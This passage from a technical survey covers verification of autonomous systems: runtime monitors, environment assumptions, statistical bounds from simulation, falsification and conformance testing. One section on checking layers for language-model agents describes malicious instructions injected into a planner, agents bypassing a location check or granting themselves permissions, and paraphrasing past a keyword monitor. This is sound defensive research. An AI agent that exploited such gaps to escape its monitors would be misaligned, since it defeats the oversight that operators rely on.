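In words, the speed must have changed as commanded, and the car must have covered its average speed times the elapsed time. A practical monitor must also allow for measurement error. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that when such a check passes, the model can get from the old state to the new one, so the safety proof covers the new state too. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older design for switching to a safe controller, and notes that ModelPlex monitors check compliance with the whole model, including the physics, not only the controller's decisions.

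The check on the motion can detect a mismatch too late to help. Suppose the car holds its speed until 40 m remain, the last point from which it could stop according to the model, and then brakes fully on a wet road that permits only 3 m/s². Half a second later the model predicts 17.5 m/s, but the car is still doing 18.5 m/s. The monitor correctly reports the mismatch, but by then the car needs 57 m to stop and has about 30 m left. The fallback action can't help, because it is the full braking already under way.

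Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback is safe only if there is a known bound on how far the real system departs from the model. For the car, such a bound might be that the brakes always achieve at least 3 m/s². Even with a monitor, the car must then always keep enough distance to stop at that rate. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adds that a fallback can undo a violation only if the offending action has had no permanent physical effect. A monitor can discard a command to accelerate before it reaches the engine, but it cannot recover the distance a car has already lost to weak braking on a wet road.

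### A robot that brakes when its assumption fails

*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) tested how much a monitor with a braking fallback helps. A simulated delivery robot drives towards an obstacle approaching in the same lane. A collision counts as a violation only if the robot is moving when it happens.

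They used the model checker Uppaal to verify this property, assuming the obstacle moves at no more than 0.2 m/s. The robot brakes when its distance to the obstacle falls to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle can travel at 0.2 m/s while the robot stops, and a buffer set by experiment. If the robot takes two seconds to stop, an obstacle moving at 0.25 m/s comes 10 cm closer than planned, which the buffer may or may not cover.

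While the robot runs, a monitor compares the obstacle's speed with the assumed limit. If the obstacle exceeds the limit, the robot starts braking as soon as the obstacle is within a certain radius. Aniculaesei and colleagues kept the assumed limit at 0.2 m/s and varied the radius and the obstacle's real maximum speed. With a suitable radius, the robot also avoided collisions with some obstacles that exceeded the limit, so the monitor extended the range of safe environments beyond what the proof covered. But sufficiently fast obstacles caused collisions even with a large radius. With too small a radius, the robot collided even when the obstacle kept to 0.2 m/s.

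The collisions at small radii show that the proof depends on more than the 0.2 m/s limit. The robot must also notice the obstacle early enough, and the monitor did not check that. The simulated program also differed slightly from the verified one, because Aniculaesei and colleagues translated the model into Python by hand and left out the robot's ability to change lanes. They list verifying this translation as future work.

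### Why the monitor needs its own verification

A monitor can also fail because of the software between it and the environment. Sokolsky and colleagues place their monitor inside the application, where it receives the data only after an input library has processed them. The contract might require each position to arrive on its own line, but if the library silently skips line breaks, the monitor cannot check whether they were there. It therefore checks a different assumption from the one in the contract, and somebody has to establish how the two are related.

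They do this by modelling the library's effects. The monitor is a state machine extracted from the application's code. To model a library function that skips line breaks, they add loops to the machine's states that accept a line break without changing state. They then check that the extended machine accepts every input the contract allows. Both versions of their distance calculator pass, so neither monitor raises false alarms about missing or extra line breaks.

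This check does not show that the monitor detects every input that the contract forbids. For example, the second version's monitor raises no alarm when missing line breaks make the calculator skip every point after the first. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest sending the number of points at the end of the data so that the monitor can detect missing ones. Engineers could also build the monitor into the library, where it would have access to the raw input.

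Engineers can find other blind spots by computing which inputs the monitor accepts but the contract forbids. Some of these inputs are harmless; for example, the first version of the calculator works without line breaks. Sokolsky and colleagues consider listing the undetected inputs easier than determining which of them are dangerous.

The problem extends beyond text formats. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that a monitor is valid only if the software that turns physical and neural states into symbols is correct. For the cruise control, that software is the abstraction engine that calculates `safe`.

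### Checking layers for language-model agents

In all these cases engineers can write down what the controller does, which is much harder for an agent whose decisions come from a large language model. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that model checking needs a well-defined rule for which states can follow each state, and that language-model agents have no such rule. They add that research on verifying neural networks has dealt with the robustness of single networks rather than properties of an agent's behaviour, such as never approving a loan the applicant cannot afford.

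Their literature review mentions no proof that a language model's own decisions are correct. The review is short, so such a proof may exist. But Akintunde and colleagues could check even their small networks for only a few seconds of flight, so a comparable proof for a language model of practical size would be very surprising.

Engineers can instead verify a layer of ordinary software that inspects each action before it is carried out. They treat the language model as a black box, so the layer has to work whatever the model does. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built such a layer for agents that plan supply convoys or military medical evacuations, or that handle personal data.

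One of their examples shows why the layer has to keep a record of earlier actions. An agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, edits the cargo list's free text to mention ammunition, and then sends the aircraft across. Each step may be acceptable alone, but an aircraft carrying ammunition must not fly under a medical marking.

The layer turns every tool call into an event and passes it to three monitors. They check whether aircraft and data go only where they are allowed, whether actions happen in the right order and in time, and what the texts contain. Each monitor can report a definite or a presumed violation, and the most serious verdict counts. The layer first tries out each call on a copy of its world model and carries it out only if the result is acceptable. The monitors can therefore report a violation before it occurs, provided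 that the world model predicts the call's effect correctly.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences for each of the two military settings. Without the layer, all nine attacks succeeded. Seven still succeeded with only one of the three monitors, and between three and five succeeded with two. With all three monitors, the layer stopped every attack and refused no legitimate sequence, as long as it also blocked presumed violations. If it only referred these to a human operator, one attack counted as successful. In 400 randomly varied scenarios per setting, the layer made no errors. It took about five microseconds per event on average.

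The random scenarios were useful mainly because they exposed a bug in an earlier version of the layer. That version refused all 33 legitimate attempts to open a data channel because two parts of the program looked up the same permission under different names. The hand-written attack that opens such a channel could not reveal the bug because it involved no permission.

The layer reads only events, so the same rules apply whether the planner is a script or a live language model. Kekatos and colleagues tried both:

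| Planner | Episodes per condition | Reached a forbidden state without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), with a malicious instruction inserted | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| The same model, no malicious instruction | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Script that ignores the rules | 400 | 308 | 0 |

With only twelve episodes, zero violations are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 24%, and the model is tiny by current standards. The 400 scripted episodes are stronger evidence, with an upper limit of 1%, but a script does not search for ways around the rules. The live planner also acted in a simulated world, so these trials don't test whether the layer's picture of the real world would be accurate.

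The layer has not been proved correct either. For the rules about order and time, Kekatos and colleagues compared their monitor with MonPoly, an established monitoring tool, and the two agreed at every point. They also implemented the other two monitors themselves, but did not compare those with an established tool.

They then attacked the layer and found two serious gaps. First, three tools could place a patient's record somewhere without passing the location check, so an agent that was not allowed to move a record to a partner's computer could copy it there. This breaks the condition that agent and environment affect each other only through the interface, and better rules would not have helped. Second, the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. In the corrected version, every tool that places records goes through the check, and permissions count only if someone other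 than the agent issued them. Kekatos and colleagues do not claim to have found every gap.

The monitor for texts still has a known weakness, because it searches only for words from a fixed list. An agent that describes ammunition in other words gets past it. Tuan and Sanyal report a similar failure at a bank, where a screening agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. In both cases, a check can run as specified and still miss the violation because the text it receives does not contain what it searches for.

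Blocking actions also reduced the share of completed missions in the scripted trials from 100% to 85%. After a refusal the planner usually found a permitted alternative, but in 60 of the 400 episodes there was none and it gave up. The small language model had 4.6 calls refused per episode even when nobody had tampered with its instructions. Doing nothing is usually a safe fallback for a data-handling agent, but it may not be for an urgent evacuation. The rules cannot express that a casualty must eventually reach a surgeon, so an agent that the layer blocks forever breaks none of them.

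## What simulated runs can show about an environment assumption

A monitor reports a broken assumption only after a run has broken it, and this is better discovered in a simulator than in the air. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) used a model checker and a flight simulator on the same agent. The agent, written in Gwendolen, makes the pilot's decisions on a simulated unmanned aircraft. It polls seven subsystems in turn, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge, a route planner and a sensor that detects other aircraft.

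### An unmanned aircraft in a flight simulator

Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties and checked them with AJPF. Some come from the British Rules of the Air. Most of the others come from interviews with experts about airmanship, which covers what a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. Three rules about collisions led to the same formula:

□(**B** intruder_aircraft → ◇**B** emergency_avoid).

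One of the three rules requires an aircraft that meets another head-on to turn right. The formula doesn't include the turn, because the route planner chooses the path once the agent switches to emergency avoidance. The proof therefore assumes that the planner steers the aircraft to the right and that the sensor reports every intruder. AJPF can't test either assumption, but a simulator with a sensor, a flight control system and a moving aircraft can.

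Another rule requires an aircraft to stay at least 500 feet away from any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. An environment model that only generates percepts contains no distances, so Webster and colleagues built a second model that includes them. They started from a recorded encounter in the simulator, in which an intruder approaches head-on and does not give way. The sensor reports the intruder at 20,000 feet, and the aircraft turns right, then turns left towards its route once the intruder is out of range. They took the aircraft's heading before the manoeuvre and after each turn from the recording, along with the time between the turns. The new model moves both aircraft at a constant altitude and gives the agent the belief `separationUnsafe` exactly when they are less than 500 feet apart. Webster and colleagues wanted to verify that the agent never has this belief.

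AJPF checked the property for every sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in steps of one metre, and it held in all 1,001 cases.

The speeds, the altitude and the direction of approach never varied, so this check amounts to little more than 1,001 simulated encounters. Webster and colleagues concede that checking a single sensor range could be seen as equivalent to testing. They reply that the checker examines every step of the run and prints the path to any error, but a simulator with a monitor attached can do much the same. Model checking would add more if several quantities varied together. Adding 100 speeds and 100 directions, for example, would produce about ten million cases.

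For this check, they also reduced the agent to the plans it needs for avoiding other aircraft, whereas the simulator ran the full agent. One of the omitted plans, such as one that handles a message from air traffic control, might delay the full agent's reaction to an intruder. They did check the emergency-avoidance formula on the full agent, but the "eventually" in that formula sets no limit on the delay.

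The simulator was most useful for assessing the new environment model. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach of the two aircraft was as follows:

| Source | Closest approach |
|---|---:|
| Environment model, first version | 1,129 ft |
| Environment model, revised | 929 ft |
| Flight simulator | 820 ft |

In the first version of the model, the aircraft changed its heading by 10.6° instantly. In the simulator it turned at 0.83° per second, so the same turn took about 13 seconds, while the intruder kept coming closer. Webster and colleagues added the turn rate to the model, which removed 200 feet of the 309-foot difference. They suspect that some of the rest arises because the simulated aircraft has to roll before it can turn. They then repeated the check for all 1,001 sensor ranges, and the property still held.

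The revised model is still more favourable than the simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the model allows only one run, and the simulator produces a different one that passes 109 feet closer to the intruder. The model therefore does not over-approximate the simulator, so the result carries over to the simulator only if the margin above 500 feet is large enough to cover the difference.

The margin is smaller for shorter sensor ranges. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012), an earlier paper by the same team, reports a closest approach of 944 feet for the first model at a range of 16,700 feet, which is 185 feet less than at 20,000 feet. If the simulator's figure fell by the same amount, it would be about 635 feet, which would still satisfy the rule but with less than half the margin. This estimate is a guess, because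 the published comparison covers only the 20,000-foot case.

Model checking also found an error that the simulated flights had missed. One property requires the agent eventually to delete any belief about its fuel level, so that it does not hold an old figure and a new one at the same time. AJPF reported a violation in less than six minutes. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in its mission but deleted it at only two. With two conflicting beliefs about its fuel, the agent might approve a route that it could not complete. The simulated flights missed the error because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. After the repair, AJPF took almost two hours to confirm that the property held.

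A more detailed environment model does not always make a check better. Webster and colleagues point out that an unrestricted environment includes head-on approaches, but a detailed model with positions and speeds may happen to leave them out, and then the checker never examines how the agent reacts to one. They recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

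The aircraft study included nothing more realistic than its simulator, so it could not reveal the simulator's own errors. Webster, Western and colleagues added trials with a physical robot in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016). The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body that picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if its sensors report that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or at least 60% in a laboratory.

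They estimated the success rate by three methods:

- *Proof*: a probabilistic model checker called PRISM calculated the rate from a formal model written by hand. In the model the person always behaves correctly, and each sensor reading is right with a probability of 95%, which was a guess.
- *Simulation*: the robot's real control code ran in the Gazebo simulator with a simulated head and hand.
- *Physical trials*: ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers after some practice.

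The first results were 100%, 80% and 88%. The formal model therefore "proved" that the robot met the factory requirement, which the trials contradict.

The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg before the person could take it, which the formal model did not include as a possibility. The proof therefore depended on an unstated assumption that the robot never loses its grip. But the simulated robot dropped the leg too often, in about 20% of runs. When Webster and colleagues tested grasping and carrying the leg 100 times, the physical robot dropped it three times.

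They corrected both models. In the simulator they replaced default values for masses, materials and joints with realistic estimates. They also made the simulated tracking system lose the leg occasionally, and by trial and error they lowered the minimum force with which the simulated person pulls from 5 newtons to 1. The formal model needed several changes:

| Formal model | Success rate |
|---|---:|
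| First version | 99.9995% |
| With the sensor error rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| With only one reading per sensor and handover | 90.0% |
| With a 2% chance of losing the grip | 88.2% |
| With a 0.2% chance of a software crash | 88.0% |

Realistic error rates alone made no visible difference, because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds until all three agreed. The error rates from the trials were for a whole handover, but the model applied them to each reading. Comparing only the model's input numbers with the measured ones would not have revealed this mistake.

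After the corrections, the three methods gave 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%. Webster and colleagues conclude that this agreement increases confidence in the result. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had adjusted both models to the same 100 trials. The last figure from the formal model is just a product of success rates:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

The first three factors are the observed rates for the pressure sensor, the location sensor and the grip in the trials, so their product must be close to 88%. With 88 successes in 100 independent attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 80% to 94%. Agreement to within 0.2 percentage points therefore can't show that any of the three figures is that accurate. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the overall match makes the simulator look better than it is, since the rates of the individual faults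 differ more.

The comparison is fairer for a requirement that nobody had tuned the simulator to match. The robot was supposed to start at restricted speed, but it broke this rule in 20 of 98 physical trials (20%) and 63 of 500 simulated runs (13%). The physical count comes from the paper's results table; the text gives 78 violations, but the table counts those 78 trials as passes. The simulator revealed the problem but probably underestimated how often it happens.

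In one of the 500 simulated runs, the robot's control code also crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner in time, a fault that had not appeared in the trials. If this happens in 0.2% of handovers, the chance of seeing it in 100 trials is only 18%. Webster and colleagues note that the crash might be due to the load on the computer running the simulation and might never happen on the real robot, but they included it in the formal model.

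Even a large number of simulated runs can't test a requirement if none of them reaches the situation it covers. One requirement limits the speed of the robot's hand when it is within 10 cm of the person. The simulated hand and person never came that close in the 500 runs, so the runs did not test this requirement. It could be assessed 90 times in the physical trials.

Another requirement forbids the robot to hand over the leg when the person is not ready. The simulator's monitor recorded 53 tests of this requirement, all passes. But the monitor's definition of "ready" was that all sensors agreed, and the simulated person was actually ready every time. The 53 cases match the total of 32 pressure sensor errors and 21 location sensor errors, so they were apparently all runs in which the robot withheld the leg from a person who was ready for it.

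### Refuting and confirming an assumption

Engineers learn most from a simulated run if they monitor both the environment assumptions A and the required property P. There are four possible outcomes:

| | P holds | P fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | The proof predicts this | The proof is wrong, or it relies on an unstated assumption |
| **A is violated** | The violation did no harm in this run | The proof does not cover this run |

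The modified cruise control of Ferrando and colleagues crashed in a run that violated A, so its proof remained correct. The handover robot belongs in the top right cell because it dropped the leg even though every written assumption held. This outcome is especially valuable because monitoring A alone would not reveal it.

If the assumption A is a safety property, a single simulated run that violates it shows that the simulator doesn't satisfy A. The real world could still satisfy A, because the simulated sensor may have a defect that the real one lacks, or the run may start from a situation that never occurs. Someone has to find out which event violated A and whether it could happen outside the simulator.

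Runs without a violation prove that the simulator satisfies A only if they cover every possible run. This is feasible if the only thing that varies is a sensor range with 1,001 possible values, though the runs still don't show whether A holds at ranges between those values. If weather, other vehicles and people also vary, there are always more untested runs than tested ones.

Liveness assumptions are harder still to check, because a finite run can neither refute nor prove one. Even if the motion planner has answered every request so far, it might never answer the next one.

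Adding a deadline, such as an answer within two seconds, makes the assumption refutable but also stronger. The version with a deadline implies the version without one, so evidence that answers arrive in time also supports the original proof. If an answer takes three seconds, the assumption with the deadline is false, but the proof may still hold because it relies only on an eventual answer. Webster and colleagues had to choose a deadline for the requirement that the robot reach a decision "within a threshold of time". They asked the robot's users and set the limit in the formal model to two seconds.

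### How many runs are enough

Although runs without a violation don't prove an assumption, they can limit how often it fails. This is useful because of what the proof has already established. Every run in which A holds also has P, so P can fail only in runs that violate A. Therefore

Pr(P fails) ≤ Pr(A is violated).

Engineers can thus test the sensors, brakes or drivers against A and obtain an upper limit on the failure rate of the whole system. If A consists of several assumptions, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, even if they tend to fail together. For example, three assumptions that each fail in at most 1% of runs give a limit of 3%. The limit may be far higher than the actual crash rate if drivers often violate A by accelerating in unsafe conditions but rarely crash.

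Let p be the probability that a run violates A. The probability of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the bound is about 3/n. The simulator in the handover study took 69.3 seconds per run on a laptop, which gives an idea of the cost:

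| Upper bound on violations | Runs needed, all without a violation | Time on one such laptop |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 34 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 5.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.4 days |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 6.6 years |

A thousand computers could finish the runs in the last row in less than three days, so the number of runs is often feasible in a simulator, but much less so in physical trials.

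The bound means that if p were 1% or more, 299 runs without a violation would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 1%. The bound also applies per run, so its practical meaning depends on what counts as a run. If a run is one approach to an obstacle and a car makes 100 approaches a day, a limit of 1% still permits an average of one violation a day.

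The calculation holds only if the runs are independent and are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Repeating one run 299 times with the same random numbers counts as a single run. The 1,001 encounters in the aircraft study used evenly spaced sensor ranges in one head-on approach, so they do not show that an aircraft gets too close in less than 0.3% of real encounters.

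If one of n runs violates A, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The crash occurred once in 500 simulated handovers, so its bound is almost 1%, nearly five times the 0.2% that Webster and colleagues put into their formal model.

If engineers repair the fault and start again, they need a new set of runs, and repeated attempts weaken the evidence. If each version of a program violates A in 1% of runs, each has about a 5% chance of passing 299 runs by luck. A team that tries 14 such versions has about an even chance that at least one passes. Anyone assessing the final clean set of runs therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it.

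### Adding the difference between simulator and world

So far p has been the probability of a violation in the simulator. To bound the probability of a violation in the real world, engineers need to know how much the simulator and the world can differ. A standard measure is the *total variation distance* δ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between the probability that a simulated run falls into the set and the probability that a real run does. It is 0 if the simulator and the world behave identically and 1 if they have no traces in common.

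The traces that violate A form one such set. The probability of a violation in the world is therefore at most the probability in the simulator plus δ. Together with the previous steps, after n clean runs this gives

Pr(P fails in the world) ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) + δ,

with 95% confidence. If δ is 0.01, the bound is 2% after 299 runs and 1.0001% after three million. Beyond the first few hundred runs, nearly all further simulation is wasted unless someone also reduces δ.

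Simulated runs can't measure δ, because their results depend only on the simulator. Three million simulated approaches on dry roads would produce the same log whether the real roads were dry or covered in ice. Measuring δ, or at least the part of it that matters, requires real runs.

The measure can also be too strict. If a simulator rounds distances to whole centimetres and a real sensor does not, their raw readings may never match, in which case δ is 1 even if the simulator is excellent. It makes more sense to calculate δ for traces of percepts, because a difference of a few millimetres disappears if both readings lead to the percept `safe`. The argument depends only on the difference between the simulator and the real system in the probability of violating A. That difference may be much smaller than δ, but it is also unknown until someone has observed the real system.

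### When the agent changes

The probability of a violation depends on both the agent and the environment, because the agent's actions affect which situations it encounters. An aircraft that turns away at 20,000 feet rarely gets near another one, so thousands of its flights may contain no data about how the sensor behaves at 600 feet. If engineers then let the agent turn later, it will encounter the situations missing from those flights. Likewise, a new version of the handover robot that reaches further forward might come within 10 cm of the person, a distance at which none of the 500 simulated runs had tested its speed.

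A proof that an environment satisfies A for every agent remains valid when the agent changes. Statistical evidence may not, so aircraft engineers who improve the agent after a simulation campaign may have to repeat the campaign.

They can sometimes avoid this by replaying the recorded percepts to the new agent. Suppose it issues the same actions as the old agent, at the same times, in all n recorded runs, and none of those runs violates A. Until the two agents first act differently, the environment receives the same actions from both. A run with the new agent can therefore violate A only if the old agent would have met the same violation or the two agents act differently during the run. Neither happened in the n runs, so the bound of about 3/n also applies to the new agent.

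If the new agent's actions differ from the recorded ones in some runs, engineers have to simulate the new agent rather than discard those runs, because those are the runs in which it might fail.

### Searching for violations

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. An event with a probability of one in a million takes a million runs on average to appear once. Engineers who mainly want to find faults can instead direct the simulation towards them. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks:

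- *falsification*, which looks for any run that violates the required property;
- *most-likely failure analysis*, which looks for the violating run with the highest probability;
- *failure probability estimation*, which calculates how often violations occur overall.

Their own method searches for near-collisions in simulated traffic. A ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system sails among several ships steered by a learning program, which is rewarded for getting close to a collision. The simulator combines compiled models that may come from different companies, and only their inputs and outputs are visible, so the learning program keeps a memory of earlier observations to make up for what it can't observe. It loses reward for abrupt changes of course, because a collision with a ship that swerves unrealistically would be of little interest.

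Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained program finds collisions in different kinds of encounter and works against another version of the collision-avoidance system. Engineers can therefore repeat the search after changing the agent without training a new program from scratch.

If half the runs in such a search end in a collision, that shows only that the learning program is good at causing collisions, not that the system would fail half the time in real traffic. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret, because it may have tried 10,000 variations of one harmless encounter. The 3/n bound does not apply, because each run depends on the results of the previous ones and none is a random sample of real traffic. Sitorus and colleagues acknowledge that falsification does not prove correctness, but they also say that a system is deemed safe if a finite exploration finds no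 failure. That is too generous without separate evidence that the exploration was thorough.

Finding even the most likely failure is not enough to determine the total probability of failure. A particular sequence of waves and course changes that ends in a collision may have a probability of one in a billion. If a million other sequences are nearly as likely and also end in a collision, the total is about one in a thousand.

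Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, describe a search whose relation to probability is easier to see. They point out that a failure often needs two rare things at once, an unusual situation and an unusual course of events within it. If each has a probability of one in a thousand, plain sampling needs about a million runs to see a single failure. Their method first trains a generative model on whole scenarios, including both the inputs and the resulting behaviour. A score S estimates how close a scenario z is to failure. The method then replaces the original probability q(z) by one that is proportional to

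q(z) · exp(βS(z)),

where a larger β favours high scores more strongly. If β is 0, nothing changes. Khandait and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with at least the same average score, this one departs least from the original by a standard measure.

For example, suppose one scenario in 10,000 fails, failing scenarios have a score of 1, and all others have a score of 0. With β = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2, each failing scenario has 10,000 times its original weight. The total weight is then 1 for failing scenarios and 0.9999 for the others, so about half of the generated scenarios fail.

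The true failure rate is still one in 10,000. To recover it, engineers must weight each failure by its original probability, q(z), divided by its new probability, which is about 1/5,000 in this case. Half of the samples are failures, so the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called *importance sampling*, works only if the search records how much more likely it has made each scenario, and most searches don't.

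Khandait and colleagues emphasise that DiffTilt's generative model need not match the real system, because computationally demanding simulations of the real system guide the score. This helps in finding failures, but undoing the change gives the failure rate under the generative model, which will be wrong if that model is inaccurate.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses importance sampling for the opposite purpose. It notes that falsification usually covers only some of the possible failures, and proposes an estimate of the failure probability whose accuracy is guaranteed for a finite number of samples.

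*Subset simulation* also estimates a probability, by dividing a rare event into a series of less rare ones, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains. For a collision, the stages could be the gap to the next car falling below 20 metres, then 10, then 5, and so on to zero. If a tenth of all runs reach the first of six stages, and a tenth of the runs that reach each stage also reach the next, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With a thousand runs per stage, this takes 6,000 runs instead of several million.

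*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing self-driving cars, recommends this technique for rare but realistic traffic situations. The method it describes learns from real data how likely different scenarios are and gives each simulated one a risk score. It then makes small random changes to the scenarios that reached the previous stage to produce more dangerous ones. Practitioners consulted for the review said that they already use similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

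Subset simulation also needs a measurable sign that a failure is getting closer. The search can move towards a collision by reducing the gap between hand and leg, but the crash of the handover robot's control code had no such warning sign, so following the gap would not have brought the search any closer to it. Each stage also starts from runs kept from the previous one, so the runs are not independent. The simple bound of 3/n therefore does not apply, and the estimate needs its own measure of uncertainty. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that publish failure rates without one.

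Every method that gives a probability also depends on how likely the simulated situations are in reality. If real drivers brake suddenly twice as often as the learned distribution predicts, the estimate will be wrong however many runs went into it. This error is part of δ. Search results depend less on these frequencies, because a possible collision is worth knowing about even if nobody knows how likely it is. But they depend on the simulator's physics as much as probability estimates do. A search for dropped table legs in the first version of the handover simulator would have found drops almost at once, but placeholder values for the robot's joints and the leg's weight would have caused most of them.

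## Comparing simulated verdicts with real outcomes

Even a large number of simulated runs can show that an environment assumption holds only in the simulator that produced them. Engineers who want to rely on the assumption in a real car or home need further justification. They can argue that real runs stay close enough to simulated ones that a test passed by a wide margin in simulation will also pass in reality, or they can run the same tests in both settings and count how often a test that passes in simulation fails in reality.

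### Margins and conformance

The first argument uses *conformance*, a formal relation between the behaviour of a model and that of a more detailed model or the real system. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roehm and colleagues, 2019) surveys and compares several such relations. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) proposes a distance in both time and value. Both systems start from the same conditions and receive the same inputs. In simplified form, their traces are (τ, ε)-close if every value in either trace is within ε of a value that occurs in the other trace at most τ seconds earlier or later.

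Suppose the property is that the distance d between a car and a pedestrian always exceeds c. The argument then goes as follows:

1. In the simulated run, the distance never falls below m.
2. Take any moment t in the real run. It has a counterpart s in the simulated run, with |d_real(t) − d_sim(s)| ≤ ε.
3. Therefore d_real(t) ≥ d_sim(s) − ε ≥ m − ε.

The property holds in the real run if m − ε > c, or equivalently, if the simulated margin m − c is larger than ε. For example, suppose c is 2.5 m and the simulated car stays at least 5.85 m away, a margin of 3.35 m. If ε is 1 m, the real car stays at least 4.85 m away. If ε is 4 m, the real car could come as close as 1.85 m, which is less than c.

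The time shift τ has no effect here because the property applies to all moments alike, but it does affect deadlines. Suppose the simulated car always brakes within 2 s of a warning. In the real run, the warning may come as much as τ earlier than in simulation and the braking as much as τ later, so closeness guarantees braking only within 2 + 2τ seconds. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for making such adjustments to a temporal-logic formula that the original model satisfies, so that the derived system satisfies the adjusted formula.

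A percept such as `safe` has no margin because it is either present or absent. Engineers therefore have to apply the argument to the measured distance, before the abstraction engine turns it into a percept. If the engine withdraws `safe` below 20 m and ε is 0.5 m, then at a simulated distance of 20.3 m the real agent may or may not receive `safe`.

The comparison depends on ε, which can't be determined from the simulator alone. Abbas and colleagues estimate it by treating the real system as a black box, giving it and the model the same inputs, and using an optimisation program to search for the inputs that make their outputs differ most. If the program finds a large difference, the two systems don't conform to the desired degree. Otherwise, the assurance is only probabilistic, because the search may have missed a worse input. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) adds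 that methods based on analysing the models can't directly handle complex or unknown dynamics.

Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why testing the required property on the real system may not be enough. A bought-in component may allow only limited observation, some requirements exist only in plain language, and nobody specifies most of what a complex machine does. If the machine behaves like a model that people trust, they have some reason to trust the unspecified behaviour too.

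### A pedestrian on a test track

The distance of 5.85 m comes from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares tests of the same driving software, Baidu's Apollo, in a real car on a California test track and in a simulator with a detailed digital copy of that track. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, pauses and walks on. Three numbers define a test: when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before pausing, and how long they pause. The centres of the car and the pedestrian must stay more than 2.5 m apart.

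About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests violated this requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but were close to failing tests (M), and two had passed and had only safe tests near them (S).

| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
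|---|---:|---|---:|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. The simulator was therefore useful for predicting which tests would be unsafe on the track, which mattered because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs.

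The exception is the first run of M3, whose closest distance differs from the simulated one by 3.91 m, more than the margin of 3.35 m. In the second and third runs, the differences are 0.51 m and 0.12 m. If engineers had seen only those two runs, they might have set ε to 1 m, well below the margin, and declared the test safe. Any ε estimated from a few real runs could be too small in the same way.

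M3 also had a larger simulated margin than S1, which Fremont and colleagues considered robustly safe. They classed M3 as marginal because small changes to its three numbers led to failures. They could not reproduce those numbers exactly on the track, where an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Conformance compares runs with the same inputs, so a margin computed for one start time doesn't cover a start half a second later.

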